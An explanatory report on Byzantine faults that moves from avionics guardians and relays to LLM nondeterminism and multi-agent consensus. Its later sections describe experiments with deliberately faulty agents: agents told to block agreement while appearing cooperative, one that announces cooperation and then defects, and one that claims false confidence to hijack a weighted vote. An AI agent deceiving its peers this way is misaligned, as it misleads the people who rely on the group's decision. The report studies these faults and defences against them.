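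Such a sequence is unlikely if the failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that radiation upsets each module once an hour on average. After one module fails, the chance that the other three all fail within the next 22 seconds is about (22/3,600)³, or one in four million. The failures would not be independent if all the modules shared a software error, and comparing two halves that run the same program would not reveal the error. Orion therefore also has a backup computer of a different type with independently developed software.

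Even with the priority table, the modules must agree on their inputs for the change from one module to another to be safe. Orion has eight power and data units that carry out commands. If module 1's message reached only four of them, the other four would follow module 2. This is harmless if both modules send the same command, but their commands might differ if they had received different sensor readings. Orion's network has three redundant copies, so a unit would miss module 1's message only if it were lost on all three.

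### Filtering by a central guardian

Self-checking pairs duplicate the electronics in every node. A central guardian, which contained TTP/C's faults in the later tests, instead places shared protection at the hub of a star network.

The guardian reads each message once, checks it and transmits it as a new signal. If a bit arrives at ½, the guardian has to read it as 0 or 1, and all receivers then get the same clean bit. The bit may be wrong, but the fault is then symmetric because the CRC gives the same result at every receiver.

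Timing works in a similar way. Suppose the receivers accept messages up to 20 microticks early or late, the guardian accepts only those within 10, and no two healthy clocks differ by more than 6. Any message the guardian passes on without further delay is at most 16 microticks off by any receiver's clock, so all the receivers accept it. The guardian may accept or reject a message near the edge of its own window, but either result applies to every receiver.

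Rushby sets two conditions for signal filtering by a guardian to work. The guardian needs a power supply separate from the sender's, because power faults are the most likely cause of intermediate voltages and slow signal edges. In the bus version of the architecture, the guardians shared a power supply with the controllers they were supposed to check. The network also needs at least two independent hubs, since a faulty guardian could make good signals worse. Two hubs serve all the nodes, so designers can spend more on each guardian than if every node needed its own.

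### Why a filter needs almost exhaustive testing

A guardian receives only one copy of each message, so unlike a majority voter, it has nothing to compare the message with and no logic that can mask a ½. If a ½ gets through its circuits, the receivers may again disagree about its value. Driscoll and colleagues therefore argue that designers must test a guardian almost exhaustively.

A deteriorating transmitter can send the filter many weak signals. If a guardian received weak messages as often as the Shuttle's computers did and failed to resolve one in a million, a weak message would get through about every 11 hours. A test with a few thousand weak signals would probably not reveal the problem.

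The tests also have to cover combinations of conditions. With 100 input voltages, 100 arrival times, 20 signal slopes, 10 temperatures and 10 supply voltages, there are 20 million combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, they would take less than six hours, not counting the time to change the temperature. This is practical, but a narrow band of bad voltages could still lie between two of the tested voltages. Another chip of the same type might have its bad band elsewhere, and the band may shift with age.

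### The filter inside every relay

Driscoll and colleagues at Honeywell argue that a full exchange also depends on a filter. Mathematicians have proved that the exchange works whatever a faulty node sends, but the proof assumes that a healthy relay receives a definite value and passes on that same value. If a relay receives a ½, some circuit inside it has to turn the ½ into a 0 or a 1.

Suppose the circuit fails to do so. Node A is faulty and sends 1 to C, 0 to D and ½ to B. B has no broken parts, but it passes on the ½.

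| Node | Directly from A | Relayed by B | Relayed by the other node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | ½, read as 1 | 0 from D | 1 |
| D | 0 | ½, read as 0 | 1 from C | 0 |

C and D disagree even though only one of the four nodes is broken. B acted as a second Byzantine node when it relayed the ½, and four nodes can tolerate only one.

The mathematics still correctly proves that nodes will agree if they handle definite values, but it does not establish that real circuits always produce such values. Machine-checked proofs like those for ROBUS also assume that healthy units produce definite values. To claim that an exchange meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a designer needs evidence about the relays' input circuits as well as a proof of the protocol. The designer of a central guardian needs the same kind of evidence.

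The two methods make equivalent assumptions but do not need equally good filters. In the example, the ½ caused disagreement only because A also sent different values to C and D. If A had sent 1 to both, each would have held two copies of the 1, and the vote would have masked whatever B relayed. A relay also usually stores a message until the next round, which gives a hovering flip-flop time to settle. If, for illustration, the chance that it is still hovering falls tenfold every nanosecond, waiting 20 nanoseconds reduces that chance by a factor of 10²⁰.

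SAFEbus also has a filter of this kind where the two halves exchange their comparison results. If a ½ got through, one half might accept a message that the other discards. Their outputs would then differ, and the next comparison would silence the module, so the system would probably lose one node.

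## Whether AI components give different receivers different answers

Self-checking pairs and votes on outputs both rely on two healthy units producing the same output when they run the same program on the same input. Large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, often don't meet this condition. The same model can return two different answers to the same request even though nothing has failed.

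Variation in an AI component's answers becomes a Byzantine fault only when several receivers rely on what should be the same answer. If two people ask a chatbot for a poem and get different poems, there is no Byzantine fault, because the poems didn't need to match.

### Two services and one power limit

Suppose a satellite has 120 watts for its camera and radio. An AI planning service divides the power between them, and a separate program controls each device. The planner can choose between two good plans, and each control program requests the current plan from it.

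| | Camera | Radio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 80 W | 40 W | 120 W |
| Plan 2 | 40 W | 80 W | 120 W |
| Camera follows plan 1, radio follows plan 2 | 80 W | 80 W | 160 W |

In the last row, the two devices overload the supply and a breaker cuts power to both. Each program's copy of the plan adds up to 120, which respects the limit, so neither program received a wrong answer or could have noticed the problem from its own copy. The planner's inconsistency is a Byzantine fault, and the resulting loss of power is a Byzantine failure.

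Four mechanisms could leave two receivers with different answers from the planner in this way: rounding, a difference in who asks, two readings of the same text, and a faulty chip. Researchers have measured some of these well, but mostly by comparing answers, without two receivers that need the answers to match.

### Rounding and batching

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Many services then pick one at random, weighted by probability. With random sampling turned off, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same text.

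An AI model often doesn't give the same answer to the same input, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, adds 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4 in a 16-bit number format. Adding from left to right gives 1,276, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1,277. A model's calculations contain many such sums, and the chip uses whichever order is fastest for its current workload.

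A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size changes with traffic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Willison, 2025) quotes a 2025 study by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this varying load as the main reason that nearly all language model services give varying answers. The satellite's camera might get plan 1 when the server is quiet, and its radio might get plan 2 when the server is busy.

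A rounding error changes the text only where two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. A near-tie is therefore similar to a voltage close to a receiver's threshold, where a small difference can change the result.

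One changed token usually changes the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from those before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server with changing batches. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched exactly. After the first mismatch, most answers had few or no matching tokens before the next mismatch.

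How often answers diverge depends heavily on the set-up. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller model on mathematics problems in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The answers diverged at some point for over 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2 per cent in a 32-bit format.

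Whether a model repeats its answers depends on the serving system as well as the model's size. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute inconsistency to size. In their tests on financial tasks, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always repeated their answers, while one with 120 billion was consistent in only 12.5 per cent of 16 runs. But Yuan and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters and Gond and colleagues tested one with 8 billion, and both models' outputs diverged.

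Differently worded outputs can still lead to the same result. The accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' model varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a contest with only 30 problems, which amounts to fewer than three problems. On a larger set, the standard deviation was about 1 point. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of the same task with OpenAI's GPT-5. The test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate stayed close to 96 per cent.

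Such averages are reassuring for someone who needs one good answer, but they don't measure whether different receivers get the same answer. The satellite's planner would score 100 per cent if it gave plan 1 to the camera and plan 2 to the radio, even though both need to follow the same plan.

Engineers can remove the variation, but this slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that keeps the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. In several tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the fixed mode produced only one. The fixed mode was about 34 per cent slower on average. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on the same server software. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the combined output for all 11 fell from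 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their own method generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in a fixed order and goes back wherever the two results differ. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

A fixed order of arithmetic on one type of chip does not guarantee the same answer on another. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the results of Thinking Machines Lab's method still depend on the chip's design. This matters because a commercial service is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains. That paper also shows how GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of requests containing only the letter "x". *Vosti* (2026) notes that the scheduler and the memory of earlier text determine the inputs to the arithmetic,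 so an error in either can change the answer even if every sum is repeatable.

### Answers that depend on who asks

A perfectly repeatable model can still give two services different answers if their requests differ. The camera's program might write in its request that the camera needs 80 watts, and the radio's program might write the same about the radio. Language models tend to favour what the person asking seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. A service that stores notes about each user can also give different users different answers through personalisation.

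Different inputs may properly produce different outputs, so the mistake here is in the design, which lets the asker's identity influence a value that both askers must share. The A330's landing at Taipei counted as Byzantine for the same reason. Studies of sycophancy usually measure how often a stated opinion changes an answer, not how often two programs end up with different versions of a shared value, so they provide no failure rate for the satellite.

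The answer can also depend on which server handles the request, and there are better figures for this. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Some groups of users were affected much more than others. About 30 per cent of those using the company's coding tool had at least one message misrouted, while on Google's cloud service fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests were.

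The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message had gone to a wrong server, the next ones from the same user probably went there too. A program that checks an answer by repeating the query may well get a second answer from the same faulty server and treat the match as confirmation.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", which is close to the definition of a Byzantine fault. However, some of that variety came from having three bugs rather than from one bug that looked different to different users.

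Users noticed the poor answers before Anthropic's own tests detected them. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when three changes to the company's coding tool each affected a different part of the traffic. Anthropic reports that its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One change, an added instruction to be less wordy, made the models' code worse until the company withdrew it four days later. A program that sends the same question before and after such a change is in effect sending two different requests, and it has no way to detect the difference.

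These incidents are the closest known cases in deployed AI systems, but they are not Byzantine failures. The postmortem describes degraded answers to separate users. In a Byzantine failure, a group of programs would have lost a service because they needed the same answer and did not get it. No accident of that kind in a deployed AI system appears to have been documented.

### One text, two readings

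Suppose the planner sends both programs the same text, and it arrives intact: "The camera may use 80 watts while the radio is on standby; otherwise each may use 60." If each program uses a language model to read it, they may disagree about whether a radio that sends only a short signal once a minute is on standby. If the camera's model counts this as standby and the radio's model does not, the camera takes 80 watts and the radio is allowed 60, for a total of 140.

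A checksum would not reveal this, because both copies are intact. The receivers are also healthy, as in the example in NASA's guide where two computers interpret identical bits differently.

The two programs could disagree even if they ran the same model. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, gave six small models the same prompts on the same hardware, with random sampling off, and changed only the number format between FP16 and BF16. Both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and BF16 uses more for range. Between 49 and 100 per cent of the prompts led to different outputs, depending on the model and the test. As with batching, this counts any difference in wording, so the share of prompts for which the outputs differed in meaning must be lower.

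Du and Khan made outputs match more often by recalculating the last step at 32-bit precision whenever the two leading tokens were nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added little delay. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier steps dominated.

One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 was a disagreement of this sort inside a single system. Some operations handled the token probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32, so they identified different tokens as the most probable. Sometimes the system dropped the most probable token from consideration. This depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

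Models also differ in how they split text into tokens before processing it. Khatchadourian and Franco cite research in which changes in how software cleans up text raised the number of tokens by up to 112 per cent and made it possible to insert hidden commands. Two receivers with different software could therefore start from different sequences of tokens, though the figure does not measure how often they would reach different conclusions.

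### Chips that miscalculate silently

The fourth mechanism is a real hardware fault. Some chips pass their tests but then calculate wrong results for certain data at certain voltages and temperatures, without signalling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025), which runs some of the world's largest data centres, puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips.

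Many of these chips are only slightly defective. Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* quotes an Intel engineer who names timing errors as the largest group. A poor connection delays a signal a little, which does no harm until the voltage drops or neighbouring circuits become busy. Intel's testers caught more bad chips when they lowered the supply voltage by as little as 10 millivolts.

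This resembles a slightly-off-specification fault, in which receivers read one marginal signal differently. Here, though, the camera's request may run on the bad chip and the radio's request on a good one, and each program receives unambiguous bits.

A defective chip tends to fail repeatedly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip hours of checking for AI chips already known to be defective, or about one every 45 days. As a rough calculation using Meta's figure, if each copy of a model runs on eight chips and one chip in a thousand is defective, a copy produces a wrong output about 8 × 10⁻³ × 9 × 10⁻⁴ = 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That is thousands of times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, though the median and Meta's figure come from different sets of chips, and many wrong outputs would never affect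 a plan.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a test on a medical model with 8 billion parameters. The experimenters took 43 exam questions that the model answered correctly and flipped single bits in one of its running sums. Flips in the 24 lowest bits had no effect. Flips in the eight highest bits changed the chosen answer in only 5.8 per cent of trials, but changed the text in 84.9 per cent. A receiver that uses only the letter of the answer would rarely be affected, but one that acts on the explanation might be.

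Such experiments measure how often a correct answer becomes wrong, not whether two receivers get different answers. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies flips in a block of stored calculations that a server reuses for every request with the same opening text, and notes that earlier measures do not show where the harm occurs. A flip in a shared block reaches all those requests, so it is closer to a symmetric fault than a fault in a chip that serves only one of them. But it might still change the camera's answer and not the radio's if the rest of their requests differed. The share of these faults that are Byzantine is unknown, as it is for aircraft.

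The receivers are unlikely to notice a wrong answer unless it is absurd. Meta's operators use several kinds of test to find bad chips. One takes 45 to 60 days to cover all their machines, and another takes a few days. Pan (2026) argues in *When the Hardware Lies* that language models have removed an older safeguard. Engineers used to rerun a program and treat any difference in its output as evidence of a bad chip, but a model's answers also vary on good chips.

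This is true of ordinary servers, but not of language models as such. In the medical test, the experimenters first confirmed that the model gave identical answers on repeated runs when they left it alone, so they could attribute every change to the flipped bit. Fixing the order of the additions therefore makes answers consistent and faulty chips easier to find.

### What carries over from avionics

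The simplest protection for the satellite is to query the planner only once. The planner stores its plan as a few numbers with a version number and a checksum, and both programs read that record. AI components are easier to deal with in this respect than weak signals on a wire, because software can copy a stored answer exactly, any number of times, and compare the copies later.

| Cause of the split | Could a program notice from its own answer? | Does one stored plan prevent the split? |
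|---|---|---|
| Rounding and batching | No | Yes |
| Different requests | No | Yes, if both programs use the same request |
| Two readings of one text | No | Only if the plan has fixed fields that ordinary software reads |
| Faulty chip in the planner | Only if the answer is absurd | Yes, but the shared plan may be wrong |

The programs still have to change plans together. Version 7 gives the camera 80 watts, and version 8 gives the radio 80 watts. If the radio changes to version 8 while the camera is still using version 7, they overload the supply as before. Each version therefore needs a starting time that both programs follow, much as the two channels of an A330 computer would have to change control laws in the same cycle.

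The programs could also exchange the plans they received before acting, and fall back to 40 watts each if the plans differ. That works if only the planner can be inconsistent. If one of the programs might also misreport the plan it received, the satellite's three nodes are too few to tolerate a Byzantine fault.

Self-checking pairs work less well with AI components. If a designer ran the planner twice and blocked the answer whenever the two texts differed, the pair might block more than nine answers in ten at the divergence rate that Yuan and colleagues measured at 16-bit precision, even with both halves healthy. Comparing only the watts would help, but the pair would still block the answer when one half chose plan 1 and the other plan 2. The designer would first need to make the model repeatable, which would slow it down.

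A repeatable pair, by contrast, can miss an error because both halves make it. If the model misreads the limit in a manual as 160 watts instead of 120, both halves will allot 80 watts to each device, and the comparison will pass. The camera and the radio will then receive the same plan and overload the supply, as in the first example. Exchanging messages would not help, because this fault is symmetric. An ordinary program would catch it by adding the two allotments and rejecting any total above 120 watts.

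AI researchers often use "Byzantine" for errors of this second kind too. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any AI agent that passes on unreliable information, including one that follows the rules but is wrong. In the paper's definitions, only deliberately hostile agents send different information to different neighbours. The measurements of rounding, routing and faulty chips show that a component with no hostile intent can also do this.

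## Agreement among AI agents when some are faulty

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can exchange messages and take actions. Agents working on the same task often have to agree on an answer, as redundant flight computers do. Experiments on groups with faulty members have produced results that seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, a single faulty agent was enough to keep eight others from agreeing. In another, groups of seven usually answered maths questions correctly even when six members were faulty. The faulty agents in these experiments were wrong, deceptive or disruptive, but they sent the same message to everyone, so their faults were symmetric rather than Byzantine in NASA's classification.

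### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it sent all the others its current number and a short justification, read theirs, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the healthy agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

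The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Even without faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 per cent with the larger model and 15.8 per cent with the smaller one. It was 46.6 per cent for groups of 4 and 33.3 per cent for groups of 16. An ordinary program would have succeeded every time after one round, for example by having every agent adopt agent 1's number.

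Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight healthy ones that ran the larger model, with 25 runs for each combination. The faulty agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number, but the simulator made them send the same message to everyone. Even one faulty agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs timed out, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

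Even with four faulty agents, the eight healthy ones made up two-thirds of the group, enough to end the game without the faulty agents' votes. With one faulty agent among nine, the rule "adopt agent 1's number" would still have produced agreement after one round, and the number would have come from a healthy agent in eight of the faulty agent's nine possible positions. All the agents had the same messages, so the failure lay in how the models chose their next number.

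In groups of the larger model without any faulty members, the success rate also fell from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent when the instructions warned that some agents might be faulty.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a similar effect in a game for four agents. Each agent sent one word to the others and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four chose the stag, each got 10 points; otherwise, those who chose it got nothing. A hare was always worth 3 points. When the instructions said that each agent could see only two neighbours' messages, all four chose the stag in 5 per cent of the rounds. They did so in every round when the experimenters imposed the same limit but mentioned neither the limit nor the number of players.

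In another version of the game, a faulty agent always sent the word "stag" and then hunted a hare. The share of rounds in which all four agents chose the stag fell from 77 per cent to zero, but this was inevitable because the faulty agent never chose it. It is more informative that the other three chose the stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and only 43 per cent in the second. They could not have exposed the faulty agent in advance by comparing messages, because it sent everyone the same word and only later acted against it.

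### Weaker models as faulty agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Seven language-model agents answered questions, exchanged their answers with neighbours and revised them. Up to six were "malicious", meaning only that they ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. Groups with six malicious members still answered 70 to 90 per cent of the maths questions correctly, depending on which agents could talk to each other. Groups of "traditional" agents, whose answers the experimenters supplied directly, tolerated only two or three malicious members. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models being more sceptical of wrong messages.

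The weaker agents were often right, however. Before any exchange, 63 to 71 per cent of all answers to the maths questions were correct. Even if the one strong agent never made a mistake, the other six must have been right at least 57 per cent of the time. A group with six "malicious" members could therefore start with a correct majority.

The groups did worse on a safety test that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Only 23 to 34 per cent of the first answers were acceptable, and the group's final answer was acceptable in 10 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the network. Each test had only ten questions, which the experimenters picked because strong and weak models differed on them.

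Zheng and colleagues then designed a vote weighted by confidence. Each agent states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. A second version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for it. In tests of this version with six weak agents, only one in seven initial answers was right, but the group reached the right answer to every question. The method had found the one reliable agent, which it can do only if the agents report their confidence honestly.

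### False confidence

Lee and colleagues' main set-up had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one. The hostile agent sent everyone a stored answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The weighted vote compares the average confidence behind each answer and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. If four agents answer 12 with a confidence of 0.9 and the hostile agent answers 7 with a confidence of 1.0, the vote chooses 7.

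The confidence-weighted method reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 81 to 50 per cent on 100 maths problems, in a network where every agent could communicate with every other. Their accuracy fell from 85 to 17 per cent on 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model.

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, does not use the confidence that agents claim in their answers. Each agent scores the other agents' answers, discards up to three that it scores below its own, and reconsiders its answer using the rest. In the same two tests, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 81 to 78 per cent in one and from 83 to 82 per cent in the other.

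The more recent GPT-5.6-sol was just as vulnerable to false confidence. In a test on competition mathematics, four agents running this model started with the right answer to every problem and faced three hostile agents. The four were right 10 per cent of the time after the confidence-weighted exchange and 93 per cent after Self-Anchored Consensus. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100 per cent, because the four were a majority of the seven agents. The vote would have taken seven model calls, while Lee and colleagues' formula gives 91 for six rounds of their method. Discussion is more useful when the agents start out weaker. On a larger set of maths problems with small models, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42 to 55 per cent and the strong agents' from 68 to 72.

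The hostile agent was also fairly easy to reject, since its answer was to a different question. A plausible wrong answer would be harder to detect, especially one the receivers might have given themselves. Lee and colleagues' definition of a Byzantine agent covers one that sends inconsistent information to its neighbours, but they did not test this behaviour.

### Why the results seem to clash

The experiments used the same word for very different faults.

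| Experiment | Group | What the faulty agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 8 healthy, 1 to 4 faulty | Tried to prevent agreement | Success collapsed with one faulty agent |
| El Mir and colleagues | 3 healthy, 1 faulty | Announced one action and took another | The four never cooperated |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 strong, 6 weak | Answered as well as they could | 70 to 90 per cent of maths answers right |
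| Lee and colleagues | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 hostile | Sent an irrelevant answer with false confidence | Confidence-weighted vote collapsed, self-scoring mostly held |

The tasks also differed in whether agents could check an answer. Any agent can check the answer to a maths question by solving it, so one correct agent can persuade six others, but no agent can check whether a random number is the right one to choose. A sensor reading on an aircraft is more like the random number, because computer B cannot work out what computer A's sensor measured and has to rely on messages. The good results on maths questions are therefore weak evidence of how well agents agree when they have to share private information.

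Zheng and colleagues write that their groups often exceeded the classical limit, which requires fewer than a third of the nodes to be faulty. Their result is consistent with the 3*m* + 1 rule because that rule covers faulty nodes that may send anything, and six weak models that try to answer correctly are a much milder problem.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explicitly relaxes the rule by treating a model's errors as crash faults, so that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones. The label is misleading because a crashed computer sends nothing, whereas a mistaken model sends a wrong answer. But 2*f* + 1 agents are still enough if a single ordinary program collects all the answers and takes the majority, because there is no second voter that could receive different answers. This also requires that at most *f* agents are wrong at the same time, which is much less likely if the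 agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Redundancy works best when failures are independent. If each of three agents is wrong on one question in ten, independently of the others, at least two are wrong on about 3 per cent of questions. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the figure is 10 per cent, and a majority vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

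*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second comparison of 349 models on questions with more options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak models with better ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

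Models that make the same error can outvote a model that is right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 questions and found that the models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who did not know which model was best. Some of the shared errors came from flawed questions, including a few that referred to a document the models did not have and one with an answer option that contradicted itself.

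Programs written by AI agents also fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a program for the same missile-defence task, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents shared.

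Voting among three of these programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. About two-thirds of all possible groups had no failures. But if programs with the same average failure rate had failed independently, two out of three would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million, and voting would have reduced failures by a factor of several hundred instead of three.

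In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, and compared groups of programs from different models with groups from a single model. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. Across groups in general, voting achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. Designers who want redundancy from AI agents should therefore use different models, but they cannot multiply the models' failure rates as they would for separate computers.

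### Right answers in different words

Voting also needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Suppose three agents reply "Give the camera 80 watts", "Camera: 80 W" and "The camera should get 80 watts". These agree, but a program that compares the text finds three different answers and no majority. Turning off random sampling does not solve this, because different models phrase things differently and the wording of a single model can still vary.

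The best remedy is to ask for an answer that can take only a few exact forms. Ron and colleagues could compare programs bit by bit because the specification required a 241-bit output. The maths tests used numerical answers, and the tests of correlated errors mostly used lettered options. For the camera, a form with one field for watts would be enough.

Some answers do not fit into such a form, so a program has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Simple similarity measures are not reliable enough for this. Manrique and colleagues compared models' answers to free-text legal questions with an expert's, using a standard score for similarity of meaning. All 15 models scored between 0.70 and 0.72, although their factual correctness, measured separately, ranged from 0.31 to 0.45. A voter that relied on the similarity score might therefore treat a right answer and a wrong one as matching.

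Another language model can do the judging, but it may share the errors of the models it judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts their wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. Judges may also disagree about which answers match, so three receivers that each run their own judge can start from identical answers and still find different majorities. One judge should therefore decide for all the receivers, or the judges should exchange their verdicts before any receiver acts.

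### Which avionics defences carry over

Sending everyone the same stored and signed copy of an answer works for AI agents much as it does for flight computers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system with this protection, in which worker agents write answers, evaluator agents score them, and the system chooses the answer with the best combined score. Jo and Park account for a faulty agent that sends different values to different agents. All agents sign their messages, and a broadcast protocol gives every healthy evaluator the same answers and scores. Each evaluator then combines the scores with a fixed formula, the geometric median, which a minority of extreme scores cannot pull far from the rest.

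Jo and Park simulated faulty workers that inserted advertisements and changed numbers, and faulty evaluators that gave full marks to a faulty worker and none to the healthy ones. They did not simulate inconsistent messages. In an example with eight healthy evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were up to six faulty evaluators, but chose a faulty worker's answer when there were seven. The healthy evaluators also made mistakes, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83 and two correct answers 80 and 56.

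The paper contains no proof specific to agents with random outputs, and it lists consistent output from such models as a challenge for future work. But the randomness does not affect agreement on a message, because the protocol only copies what the model has already written. The classical proofs therefore apply as long as ordinary software does the copying.

A signature identifies who sent an answer but does not show that the answer is right. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as the main limitation of signed messages between agents, because messages from a compromised signer pass undetected. An inconsistent agent could also sign two different plans, which receivers would discover only by comparing their copies. A stricter design would keep the signing key in a small ordinary program that signs only one plan for each version number.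 The model could still produce two plans, but receivers would accept only the signed one. Like a central guardian, the program would turn a Byzantine fault into a symmetric one and would need equally careful testing.

Full exchange also works for AI agents, as long as the relays pass on the exact message. If a healthy agent forwards its own summary of a plan, it may change "up to 80 watts" to "80 watts" for only one receiver. It then acts as a second Byzantine node, like a relay that passes on a ½. After the exchange, the agents should use a fixed rule to choose from the list. Berdoz and colleagues' groups did poorly because the models negotiated over a choice they could have made immediately with such a rule.

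Shutting down on disagreement works less well, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two different models are each wrong on 10 questions out of 100, and both are wrong on 5 of these. At the rate that Kim and colleagues measured, they give the same wrong answer to 3 of the 5. A self-checking pair would let those 3 errors through, compared with 10 for a single model. It would also stop on 12 questions, and on 10 of these one of the models would have been right. If the errors were instead independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the pair would let through only one error in every 300 questions.

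A system that stops so frequently needs a safe fallback, such as the satellite's 40 watts for each device. A docking spacecraft may not have time to wait, so a group of agents that stalls could be as dangerous as one that agrees on the wrong command.
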